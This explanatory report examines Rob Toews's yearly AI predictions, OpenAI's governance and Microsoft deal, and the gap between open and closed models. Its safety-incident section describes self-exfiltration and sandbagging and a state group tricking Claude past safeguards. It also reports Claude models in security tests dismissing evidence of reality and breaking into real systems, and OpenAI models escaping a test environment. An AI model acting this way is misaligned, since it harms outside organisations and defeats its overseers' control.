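# Rob Toews on the competition between OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

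## Who Rob Toews is and how he grades his forecasts

Rob Toews is a partner at Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in young artificial intelligence (AI) companies, and he runs its San Francisco office. He also writes a regular AI column for Forbes, where he publishes ten predictions for the year ahead each December. Twelve months later, he marks each one right or wrong. Several of the predictions concern OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which have competed to build the most capable general AI models and are known in the industry as frontier labs.

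Toews came to AI through self-driving cars. He began in management consulting at Bain & Company, then earned law and business degrees at Harvard. In 2015 he worked on autonomous-vehicle policy as a staffer in the Obama White House. He then helped lead the strategy team at Zoox, a robotaxi start-up that Amazon later bought for $1.3 billion. According to his official biography, Radical Ventures' *Rob Toews*, he also ran AI investing at another venture firm, Highland Capital Partners, before joining Radical. In Hg's *Predicting AI*, a 2026 podcast interview with a firm that invests in software companies, he recalled starting the column in 2019 and writing the first list of predictions at the end of 2020.

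OpenAI makes ChatGPT. In *Grading Our 2025 AI Predictions*, Toews (2025) put its annualized revenue (a recent month's or quarter's revenue, scaled up to a full year) at $20 billion at the end of 2025, up from $6 billion at the start. Anthropic develops the Claude models and a popular programming tool, Claude Code. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory. It builds the Gemini models and can draw on the profits of Google's main business. Meta, the owner of Facebook, became important in AI through Llama, a family of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run under a licence. By 2026 Toews no longer placed Meta in the top group, and he told Hg that only three true frontier labs were left in the West.

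### Radical's investments

Radical has money in the industry that Toews writes about. He told Hg that the firm manages about $3 billion and invests at every layer, from energy and chips to models and applications. In September 2026 it opened another fund with well over $1 billion for companies "on a path to becoming the next trillion-dollar businesses", as BetaKit reported in *Radical Ventures launches Canada's largest AI fund with $1-billion USD first close* (2026).

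One of Radical's holdings, the Canadian company Cohere, competes directly with the labs. It builds language models for businesses and governments, which OpenAI also wants as customers. Radical backed Cohere early and publicised its first large funding round, a $40 million Series A, in September 2021. Four years later Radical and Inovia Capital led a $500 million round that valued Cohere at $6.8 billion, according to the law firm Torys in *AI firm Cohere raises US$500 million* (2025). Toews himself led Radical's investments in Reka, which builds models that handle images and video as well as text, and in Hebbia, which sells an application for finding answers in large collections of documents.

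Radical Ventures does not appear to own a stake in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. Its index lists 273 posts from autumn 2020 to August 2026, and many announce investments, but no title announces one in any of the four. Toews's biography names none either, though it mentions other investments "still in stealth". Headlines alone can't rule out a small or indirect holding. Radical does have looser ties to OpenAI and Google. In March 2023 OpenAI's chief technology officer joined the board of Unlearn, a clinical-trials company that Toews had backed for Radical. In August 2026 Radical announced an investment in Discovery Loop, the new company of Jeff Dean, for many years one of Google's leading AI scientists.

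Several of the forecasts are relevant to these holdings. For 2024, Toews predicted that the best closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's products or paid interface, would stay ahead of the best open ones, which bears on the products Cohere and Reka sell. For 2025, he predicted that the labs would start building applications, which could make them competitors of Hebbia.

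The overlap is clearest in his grading of a 2025 prediction about scaling laws, the regular patterns by which a model improves as its developers add data and computing power. Toews marked the prediction right, and one of his two examples from biology was Nabla Bio, a protein-design company whose paper he quoted. Radical had led Nabla Bio's Series A the year before, but he did not mention this in the post. He also had evidence from the robotics company Generalist AI and from Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, so the verdict would probably have stood without Nabla Bio, but he should have told readers about the investment.

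His views don't always favour his firm. In the Hg interview he suggested that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind might be an enduring top tier, which would exclude Cohere and Reka. He also argued there that the labs would never give most specialised software markets their full attention, which would benefit his firm because it has invested heavily in applications.

### Ten predictions, two marks

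Toews states each prediction in a headline of one or two sentences, without a probability. In *How Accurate Were Our 2024 AI Predictions?* (2024), he counted six of his ten predictions for 2024 as right. He counted five of ten right for 2025.

| No. | Prediction for 2024 | Mark | Prediction for 2025 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nvidia pushes hard to become a cloud provider | Right | Meta starts charging for Llama | Wrong |
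| 2 | Stability AI shuts down | Wrong | Scaling laws appear in robotics and biology | Right |
| 3 | The term "large language model" becomes less common | Wrong | Trump and Musk fall out, with consequences for AI | Right |
| 4 | The best closed models stay well ahead of open ones | Right | Web agents go mainstream | Wrong |
| 5 | Fortune 500 companies create Chief AI Officers | Right | Serious efforts to put data centers in space take shape | Right |
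| 6 | An alternative to the transformer, the dominant model design, wins real adoption | Right | AI passes a "Turing test for speech" | Wrong |
| 7 | Regulators challenge cloud companies' investments in AI start-ups | Right | Major progress on AI that builds better AI | Right |
| 8 | The relationship between Microsoft and OpenAI begins to fray | Right | Frontier labs begin moving into applications | Right |
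| 9 | Some hype moves from AI back to crypto | Wrong | Robotaxis win at least 10% of ride-hailing in five US cities | Wrong |
| 10 | A US court rules that training on internet data violates copyright | Wrong | The first real AI safety incident occurs | Wrong |

Toews marks his predictions only right or wrong, so a near miss counts as wrong. In October 2025 Waymo had 24% of the ride-hailing market in San Francisco, 16% in Phoenix and 13% in Los Angeles, but only 8% in Austin and 6% in Atlanta. His robotaxi prediction required five cities, and the last two fell short, so he gave it the same mark as his prediction that Stability AI would shut down. He told Hg that he tries to be "a somewhat hard grader".

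It matters more that Toews gives no probabilities. Forecasts with stated probabilities can be properly scored, for example with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome (1 if the thing happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. Toews plainly doesn't use "will" to mean certainty. If he did, his 2024 list would score 0.4 and his 2025 list 0.5, both worse than always answering 50%. Without probabilities, five out of ten could be a good result if the predictions were long shots, or a poor one if they were safe bets.

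Outsiders have supplied a few of the missing probabilities. Users of Manifold, a play-money prediction site, opened markets on the 2025 predictions, each to be settled by Toews's own verdict. Early on, traders put the chance of success at 31% for *9. Robotaxi services will win double-digit market share in ride-hailing* and 40% for *10. The first real AI safety incident will occur*. Toews had stated both forecasts without hedging, and both failed.

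His choice of words also affects the score. Four of the twenty predictions have a condition that anyone could check with almost no judgement: Stability AI shutting down, the copyright ruling, Meta charging for Llama, and the robotaxi shares. All four were wrong. Many of the ones he marked right depend on phrases like "begin to", "meaningful" or "major progress". The Chief AI Officer forecast is an exception, since it was fairly easy to check and came true. Trump and Musk indisputably fell out, but Toews had also predicted meaningful consequences for AI. He admitted to some speculation on that part, arguing that OpenAI would have had a harder time in Washington if Musk had kept his influence.

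The prediction about AI that builds better AI is a more mixed case. Toews marked it "right" while conceding that no one had yet got such self-improvement to work. But the excerpts from his column that Radical Ventures published in December 2024 included a concrete milestone, that a top conference would accept a paper written entirely by an AI agent. By his account, that happened in 2025, when the start-up Intology got one into the main proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Precise forecasts may be harder to get right, which could explain part of the general pattern. Even so, the six and the five are weaker evidence of his foresight than the same totals on twenty checkable questions would be.

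Toews told Hg that policy and public perception are easier to predict than technical capabilities, which jump in ways nobody expects. On a rough sorting of his forecasts from the two graded years, about two of five on policy and perception came true, compared with four of seven on technology. These numbers are too small to disprove his claim, but they are a reason to doubt it.

### The ninth prediction for 2025

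The ninth prediction for 2025 is about Klarna, a Swedish payments company, in Radical Ventures' December 2024 post, but about robotaxis in the grading a year later. The Klarna forecast was that the company's claims about its use of AI would "prove to be wildly overstated" as it prepared to sell shares to the public.

The Manifold market already listed the robotaxi version as number nine by February 2025, with a long passage from the Forbes column in which Toews referred to 2025 as "next year". Neither Radical nor Toews explains the difference in these posts. Because of this difference, the Klarna forecast received no mark in the December 2025 grading.

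### A worked example: the first "real AI safety incident"

Toews's tenth prediction for 2025 was that the first real AI safety incident would occur. He used "AI safety" to mean the danger that AI systems might start acting in "misaligned ways", contrary to human interests or intentions, and that people might be unable to stop them. He treated surveillance and bias as separate problems.

His two examples were a model secretly copying itself to another server to preserve itself, which researchers call self-exfiltration, and a model deliberately doing badly on tests of its abilities to escape stricter scrutiny. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had already used certain prompts to get frontier models to behave this way. Toews predicted the first case outside the laboratory, and he expected people to catch it before it did any real harm.

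In December 2025 Toews marked the prediction wrong. Anthropic had reported a cyberattack that year in which a Chinese state-sponsored group tricked Claude past its safeguards and set it to break into chosen organisations, largely on its own. Toews excluded the attack because the hackers had defined the goals and directed the high-level actions, so Claude was doing what its users wanted. That seems right, and it counted against his own score. One Manifold trader had wanted to bet the market down to 20% but held back for fear that Toews would judge in his own favour, since many of his earlier verdicts had looked questionable.

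In explaining the verdict, however, he described a narrower kind of incident, in which a system was "formulating and acting on its own goals" in open conflict with what its users intended. A year earlier, he had given the example of a model that hid its abilities to advance "whatever goals it has been given". The 2024 text also mentioned a system pursuing "its own goals", and the choice between the two ideas made no difference to the verdict in 2025.

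On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems, as it recounts in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, security tests in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing partner had left them online, and they got into the production systems of three organisations. Anthropic found these incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and by September 9 it had disclosed a fourth.

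Toews's reason for excluding the 2025 attack does not apply here, since none of the testers wanted Claude inside those systems. In its September 2026 alignment assessment, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. These incidents meet the forecast's broad 2024 wording, or come very close.

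The four cases probably don't fit the narrow wording. The testers set the goal, and the models pursued it too far but didn't replace it with one of their own. Anthropic also found no attempt at concealment in these cases, whereas almost every example Toews gave involved deception. A defender of the narrow reading could add that the models were told it was all a simulation, but the models dismissed evidence to the contrary, which weakens that excuse.

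The excuse is even weaker for a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported on August 4. The testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet, and it took unauthorised actions there. Anthropic left this incident out of its September assessment and planned to examine it separately. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate the incidents in the assessment.

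These disclosures don't make the forecast for 2025 correct, because the first of them came seven months after the year ended. Toews had ended his grading by saying that such an incident "will happen eventually". He has made no known statement on whether one now has.

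## Who controls OpenAI: the board, Microsoft and Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research organisation. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all humanity. Training large models soon cost more than a charity could easily raise, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary. Investors could earn returns up to a cap, the nonprofit was entitled to anything above it, and the nonprofit's board controlled the whole enterprise.

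Microsoft became OpenAI's most important investor. *Are Microsoft and OpenAI becoming full-on frenemies?* (Goldman, 2024) reports that it invested $1 billion in 2019 and committed another $10 billion in 2023, much of it as computing power. In return, Microsoft could reuse OpenAI's models and held a minority stake in the for-profit subsidiary. Although it provided most of OpenAI's funding, it had no seat on the board, and the few directors could formally dismiss the chief executive without consulting it. The board alone would also decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI systems.

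### The firing and the return

The directors used that power on November 17, 2023, when they fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, told him on a video call that he was fired and that the announcement was about to go out. This account of the call comes from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, as retold in *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志. The board's public statement accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with it and gave no details. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, heard the news only minutes before everyone else.

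More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had earlier told the board about problems with Altman's management, yet 中国企业家杂志 reports that she was the first to sign. Sutskever signed too. Microsoft couldn't outvote the directors, but it made the threat credible. It had offered to hire Altman, and the letter's signatories said it had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI.

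Four days after firing Altman, the board agreed to take him back. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted to remove him, lost their seats, as did Sutskever. Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora, was the only director to stay. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Nadella said in an interview during the crisis that Microsoft was "never going to get back into a situation where we get surprised" like that.

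Specialists in corporate governance told MacLellan (2023), in *3 problems with the new OpenAI board*, that the directors needed a proper succession plan because the episode had shown how much OpenAI stood to lose if Sam Altman left.

### Jordan Jacobs's explanation

Toews appears to have said almost nothing publicly about the crisis. His only known remark came two years later, when he wrote in passing that the board had "shocked the world by abruptly firing Altman". He did not say whether the directors were right. The highlights of his 2024 predictions, which Radical published soon after the crisis, don't mention it.

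Radical's main response came from Toews's colleague Jordan Jacobs, the firm's co-founder and managing partner. In *What's happening at OpenAI*, Jacobs argued that the trouble went deeper than a dispute about safety or speed. OpenAI's mission was to do research for everyone's benefit, but the cost of computing had pushed it to take money from investors who wanted a return, and winning the race to sell AI products required a focus on the good of one company. He saw Altman's firing as the culmination of a conflict that had been visible for years.

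Jacobs contrasted OpenAI with Cohere, a competitor that Radical had backed early. He wrote that he and his colleagues had noticed OpenAI's problem before Cohere was incorporated in 2019, and that Cohere therefore had a plain commercial mission with "no tension" between its aims and its work. As an investor, Jacobs had a stake in this flattering comparison, and he published it while OpenAI was in turmoil. The comparison also proves little, because a company founded only to sell software has no charitable mission that its business could violate.

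His diagnosis is still partly right. According to Hao, after the 2019 Microsoft deal, some members of a team led by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, believed that Microsoft had received more access to OpenAI's technology than Altman had told them. That dispute was about both commerce and Altman's candour, so it is hard to separate Jacobs's explanation from the board's. The staff letter fits his essay less well, because he expected such a conflict to divide employees who had joined for different reasons, but nearly all of them took the same side.

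### Who can remove the chief executive now

Altman's firing and reinstatement set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. In December 2024 the company proposed to let the business run itself and leave the nonprofit to do philanthropy. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities there, obtained 20 concessions before agreeing not to object. OpenAI completed the change on October 28, 2025.

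The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, meaning a company with a legal duty to pursue a stated mission as well as profit. Investors no longer face a cap on their returns. When the deal closed, the Foundation owned 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%.

Boards normally hire and dismiss chief executives, so the board of OpenAI Group would presumably decide whether to remove Altman. The Foundation appoints every director on that board and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

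Shareholders have also gained the power to remove a director by a two-thirds vote, though those other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). If votes followed the stakes held when the restructuring closed, investors would have needed about nine-tenths of all the shares outside the Foundation, including Microsoft's, to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes.

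The Foundation therefore has a strong legal position, but its directors are largely supervising themselves. At closing, seven of the eight, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI has since added the heads of two financial companies, Nubank and BNY, to both boards. Both are customers that OpenAI features on its website, which Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against the original restructuring plan, considers a possible conflict of interest.

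The agreement with the attorneys general also required a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board, and the OpenAI Foundation has now appointed Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. Unless someone has left, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards, so most of the people deciding whether to overrule the company's board would be members of it.

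On paper, safety is the exception, because the company's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions, and a Foundation committee can stop a model's release. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay and had met no resistance.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had taken a week to realise that its own models were responsible. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had played any part in the decisions that led up to the attack, and found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to oversee the company.

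So the directors could probably fire Altman again. But the first attempt failed because the staff would not stay without him, and the restructuring did not address that. Directors who remember 2023 would want his consent, or at least a successor the staff would accept.

### Did the Microsoft relationship fray?

Toews predicted that in 2024 the relationship between Microsoft and OpenAI would "begin to fray". He expected OpenAI's push for business customers to bring it into competition with Microsoft, which sold AI to the same companies. He also thought Microsoft had good reasons to look for other suppliers. OpenAI's models were expensive to run at scale, and Microsoft was already developing small models of its own. In Radical Ventures' *10 AI Predictions for 2024*, he also cited Microsoft's new partnership with Cohere. More broadly, he argued that the two organisations' cultures and histories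 were so different that they would "inevitably" come to disagree about safety, regulation and public accountability.

Toews marked the prediction right in December 2024, and the evidence from that year supports him. In March Microsoft set up a division called Microsoft AI under DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and paid $650 million for rights to the technology of his start-up, Inflection. By May Microsoft was reportedly preparing a large model to compete with OpenAI's. Still, this was one of his loosely worded forecasts, and Microsoft was already likely to hedge its reliance on OpenAI to some extent before Toews published, because of Nadella's unpleasant surprise in November 2023.

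The larger changes came later, in two new agreements. Microsoft announced the first on the day of the restructuring (Microsoft, 2025) and the second six months afterwards (Microsoft, 2026).

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models | Through 2032, including models built after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Where OpenAI can sell | API only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud; other products on any cloud | Everything on any cloud, normally on Azure first |
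| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until an expert panel confirms AGI | Through 2030, up to a fixed total |
| Other changes | Microsoft can pursue AGI without OpenAI; OpenAI will buy another $250 billion of Azure services | Microsoft stops sharing its own revenue with OpenAI |

OpenAI's board gave up significant power, since it can no longer shut Microsoft out by declaring that AGI has arrived. Microsoft gave up its exclusive position, and Amazon, Microsoft's main cloud competitor, has since completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI for a stake of roughly 5%, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

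As Toews expected, Microsoft has found other suppliers. By June 2026 it had its own frontier models, Sweezy reported in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (2026). Microsoft also owns part of Anthropic, and that stake added $3.2 billion to its profit in a single quarter, according to Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026).

Yet the two companies remain closely tied financially. Microsoft booked $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, which was most of its AI business, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming*. On the day that figure came out, a Microsoft executive told staff to use OpenAI's model by default in their own work.

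The exclusive partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft seems to have become an ordinary, though very large, commercial one. Toews was right about the direction of the change and the business reasons for it, though "fray" suggests more of a breakdown than there seems to have been. His broader argument has less support, since the new agreements mostly settle who may sell what, where and for how long. There is little sign that the relationship changed because the companies disagreed about safety or public accountability.

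### The forecast that Altman would step aside

In *10 AI Predictions For 2026*, Toews predicted that Altman would step down as OpenAI's chief executive that year. He expected the board and OpenAI's leaders, "including Altman himself", to conclude that someone else should lead the company as it prepared to go public. Altman would announce the "tightly choreographed" handover on his own terms, and outsiders would never learn whether he had chosen to leave or been forced out. Toews considered Fidji Simo the most logical successor. She was then in charge of OpenAI's applications and had taken the grocery-delivery company Instacart public.

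With less than four weeks of the year left, the forecast is almost certainly wrong. Altman was still chief executive on December 1, 2026, when he appeared on stage with the head of Amazon's cloud business (Moore, 2026, *The rate of change has really been astonishing*). The assumption that any change would need Altman's cooperation was nevertheless sensible, given the events of 2023.

Toews was wrong about the successor, Fidji Simo, for a reason he could not fairly have been expected to foresee. Simo went on medical leave in April. In July she gave up her post for a part-time advisory role because a chronic illness had worsened, according to *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job* (Stanciuc, 2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, had already taken over product strategy during her leave. By late August he was running the company's daily operations while Altman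 kept his title, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), which cites The Verge. This was at most a partial handover, whereas Toews had predicted a new chief executive. Brockman is also a long-standing ally of Altman rather than an outsider with experience of public markets.

Altman has still given people grounds for the premise. In spring 2024 he told students at Stanford that he did not care whether OpenAI burned $500 million or $50 billion a year, as long as it could pay its bills and was making AGI. Shareholders in a public company would care a great deal. They would also have to rely on what he told them, and OpenAI's board once fired him, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Other companies have changed chief executives before going public. Google brought in Eric Schmidt three years before it listed, and Uber replaced its founder, Travis Kalanick, two years before it did.

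Going public evidently doesn't require a new leader, though, since plenty of founders have stayed. Mark Zuckerberg took Facebook public and still runs it, and Jeff Bezos led Amazon for more than two decades after its listing. Jensen Huang had run Nvidia for 33 years, most of them as a public company, when he resigned in November 2026. Uber's investors forced Kalanick out after a string of scandals had led them to see him as a liability.

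At OpenAI, the people with the most to lose have tended to see Altman as an asset. He secured Microsoft's first billion, and raising money is especially important at a company that expects to need so much. His departure in 2023 nearly led most of the staff to quit, and losing him again shortly before a share sale would alarm the investors a new chief executive was supposed to reassure. If he lacks patience for budgets and quarterly reports, the board can hire people under him to handle them. OpenAI tried this with Simo and is now relying on Brockman, although Simo's illness showed how fragile such an arrangement can be.

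In *We now have an AI research intern*, Constantin (2026) reported in September that Altman had no timeline for a share sale. The delay has given OpenAI less reason to hurry, but it does not excuse the forecast, because Toews predicted in the same list that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. He expected the preparations alone to lead to Altman losing the job.

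## Open and closed models: Meta, the Chinese labs and the gap to the frontier

Toews also used OpenAI as his main example when he argued that closed models would stay ahead of open ones. At the end of 2023 the strongest models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, were closed, but many supporters of open models expected to overtake them, perhaps within a year. In the excerpts that Radical Ventures published, Toews predicted that the best closed models would stay meaningfully ahead "in 2024 (and beyond)", but said he was not arguing against open models, which he expected to play a critical part in spreading AI.

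His reason was that catching up with a frontier is easier than setting a new one. The first lab to try an unproven design at full scale may spend a fortune and get nothing for it. If the design works, other labs learn that it does and can build their own version with much less risk.

Toews illustrated this with the mixture-of-experts design, in which a model contains many smaller networks but uses only a few of them for each piece of text, so a very large model takes less computing power to run. One of Alibaba's Qwen models has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion at a time, according to Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress. Toews said OpenAI took a considerable risk by building GPT-4 this way, because nobody had shown that the design would work at that scale. The French company Mistral released its own mixture-of-experts model several months later.

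The example is imperfect because OpenAI was partly a follower too. Google researchers had described mixture-of-experts language models with more than a trillion parameters in 2021, although GPT-4 took far more computing power to train. More importantly, the advantage of going second doesn't explain why the leader has to be closed, since a lab could set a new frontier and then give its model away. Toews's forecast also depends on a company that has paid for the risky first attempt wanting to charge for the result. Any lead will also be shorter if the leader is easier to follow.

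### The verdict on 2024

In December 2024 Toews judged the forecast correct. He wrote that the gap had seemed to be closing, because of Meta's Llama 3 models and the long delays to GPT-5, until OpenAI released o1. This reasoning model worked through a problem at length before answering, so OpenAI could improve its answers by using more computing power on each question as well as in training. Toews granted that open alternatives had appeared within months and that some, including Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, seemed to rival o1's performance.

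That concession is awkward for him because he had predicted a gap in performance, but defended the verdict by arguing that the most important "zero-to-one innovations" still came from closed labs. A closed lab could invent every new method and still have no meaningful lead in performance if open competitors matched each one within weeks. The verdict was probably right, though. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an analysis, updated in February 2025, which found that models with downloadable weights still lagged behind the top performers.

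### How large the lead is now

Toews did not say how large a "meaningful margin" is, so the accuracy of his forecast depends on whether a lead of a few months counts. Epoch AI measures general ability with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The table lists Epoch's results alongside a UK AI Security Institute study of hacking ability, reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and a rough overall estimate from the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights*.

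| Date | Measure | How far open models trailed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General ability | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| August 2026 | Hacking ability | 4–7 months | Semafor |
| August 2026 | Overall estimate | About 6 months | Astral Codex Ten |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
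| October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

Most of the later rows measure narrower abilities, so they don't show that the gap is growing. But a lag in months can understate the gap, because it is typically measured from the first closed model that did equally well and ignores how far the closed labs have moved since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June 2026. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on an index of benchmark results, level with a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had released 3.4 months earlier. By then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 60.

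Epoch AI's figures for early 2026 are consistent with this. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Benchmarks may also overstate how good open models are. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that closed models tend to be more robust and more generally useful than open models with similar scores. Closed labs also have their models for some time before releasing them. Counting from when a closed lab first has a capability internally, Lambert puts open models' delay at 6 to 18 months, Interconnects reported in April.

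Open models have improved a lot since then. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, wrote that no one had used DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model that caused a sensation in January 2025, for economically valuable work. They thought GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, the latest models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot, could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's fortune. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Oxide and Friends*, thought Kimi K3 could stand "toe-to-toe" with closed frontier models. But Epoch AI later found that GLM 5.3 was still six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking, which is only one skill.

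A few months can matter a great deal in computer security. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Attackers can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. If closed models reach a dangerous level half a year before open ones, defenders have some time to prepare. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar argument about AI takeover. But for a company that wants to automate routine customer service, last spring's best model may be good enough.

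The lead seems meaningful, both as measured and to anyone who needs the best model available. Toews's prediction that it would last "and beyond" has held for almost three years, though closed labs have to regain the lead every few months.

### Meta closes its models

Meta was the obvious candidate to prove Toews wrong, because it could fund expensive models from its advertising profits and give them away. But in his forecast for 2025, as quoted by Radical Ventures, Toews expected Meta to keep Llama open while tightening its licence, so that companies using it commercially above a certain scale would have to pay. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users already had to ask Meta for a licence.

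Toews graded the forecast as wrong and described a year of upheaval at Meta. Llama 4 had a disappointing debut, while DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot released better open models. Mark Zuckerberg then offered individual researchers as much as $1 billion, cut hundreds of AI jobs and reorganised the division several times. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief scientist, left. Meta also spent $14 billion on a deal with Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as its chief AI officer. Toews said Meta had "essentially acquihired" Wang and Scale, meaning it bought the company mainly for its people, although Meta legally took only a 49% stake.

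Toews was roughly right about Meta's motive, but he overestimated Llama. Meta could charge large companies for it only as long as they had no better free alternative. Meta's own position became a good example of how quickly followers can catch up. Toews's colleague Welch (2026) pointed out in *Themes in AI to Watch in 2026* that by September 2025 Qwen had overtaken Llama as the most-downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face.

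By the end of 2025 Toews thought the Llama line was probably finished. He mentioned widespread speculation that Meta's next flagship, code-named Avocado, would be closed, and thought Meta would very likely try to make money from its frontier models. Meta released Muse Spark on April 8, 2026. Epoch AI lists it as available only through an API, and Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, also reports that Meta has stopped releasing the weights of its newest models. The investor Tunguz (2026) included Muse Spark in a list of open releases, but this looks like a mistake.

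Toews deserves only a little credit for expecting this, because by his own account speculation about it was widespread. Still, Meta's change of course supports his general view better than o1 did. Muse Spark scored 155 on Epoch's index, one point below GPT-5.4 and above Kimi K2.6, a leading Chinese open model that Moonshot released twelve days later. Meta gave its models away while it was behind but kept Muse Spark closed when it had nearly caught up, as one would expect if companies want to charge for a frontier model once they have paid for it.

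### Whether the Chinese labs are pulling back

In June 2026 Toews appeared on Unsupervised Learning, a podcast hosted by Jacob Effron, a managing director at the venture firm Redpoint. The other guest was Ari Morcos, who runs Datology AI and used to do research at Meta. According to the show's summary, open-weight AI near the frontier "looks like it may be disappearing" because Meta and the Chinese labs were pulling back (Effron, 2026, *AI Vibe Check*).

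Those are the show's words, and the summary doesn't attribute the view to either guest. It credits Morcos with a separate claim about the future of APIs and mentions that Toews stood by his forecast that Altman would lose his job. No known quotation gives Toews's own answer on open models.

None of Toews's ten predictions for 2026 is about open models. The closest is his forecast that China's chip industry would make clear progress that year but remain far behind Nvidia's best products. If he is right, Chinese labs should gradually get more computing power, which would help them keep up with American labs.

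The show's claim had some basis. Alderson found that Alibaba was increasingly offering models only through its API and that other developers had added conditions to their licences. But a reader of the newsletter ChinaTalk argued that the Chinese labs were becoming "hybrid" rather than closed. Moonshot, for instance, released Kimi K2.6 under a permissive licence and raised the price of its own API by 58% in the same week. The free weights attracted users, and Moonshot made its money from those who preferred not to run the model themselves.

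Within weeks of the episode, the claim looked much weaker. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model on July 16. Soon afterwards, Lambert noted that Xi Jinping had publicly committed to openness as a strategy and that Alibaba had announced its next big Qwen model would also be open. Meta had pulled back from open models, but the leading Chinese labs had done so only briefly, if at all.

A shortage of money may threaten open-weight labs more than any change of policy. Following the frontier is cheaper than setting it but still expensive, and DeepSeek had to raise $7.5 billion to keep competing, according to Evans (2026). In mid-2026 Lambert expected the Chinese open-weight labs to run into funding trouble first, possibly before the end of the year. He expected their models to show the effects three to nine months later, so it is too early to say whether he was right.

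Followers can save money through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of doing this on a large scale through fake accounts. If such accusations are true, closed labs are paying part of the cost of developing open models, as Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*. That would strengthen Toews's argument, since the followers would depend on the leading labs. But Lambert thinks many of the claims about distillation are bad, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of the Chinese labs' progress comes from it.

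### The case for open models

Supporters of open models can make their case without showing that these models will take the lead. An open letter published by Microsoft (2026) in August argued that people will judge American leadership "not by one frontier AI model" but by whether the country builds an open ecosystem that reaches every sector. Companies can adapt open models to their needs and run them on their own machines, so sensitive data never has to leave. According to the newsletter A Letter a Day, Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, built one of its models on Kimi, and Airbnb chose Qwen over ChatGPT for its customer service agent.

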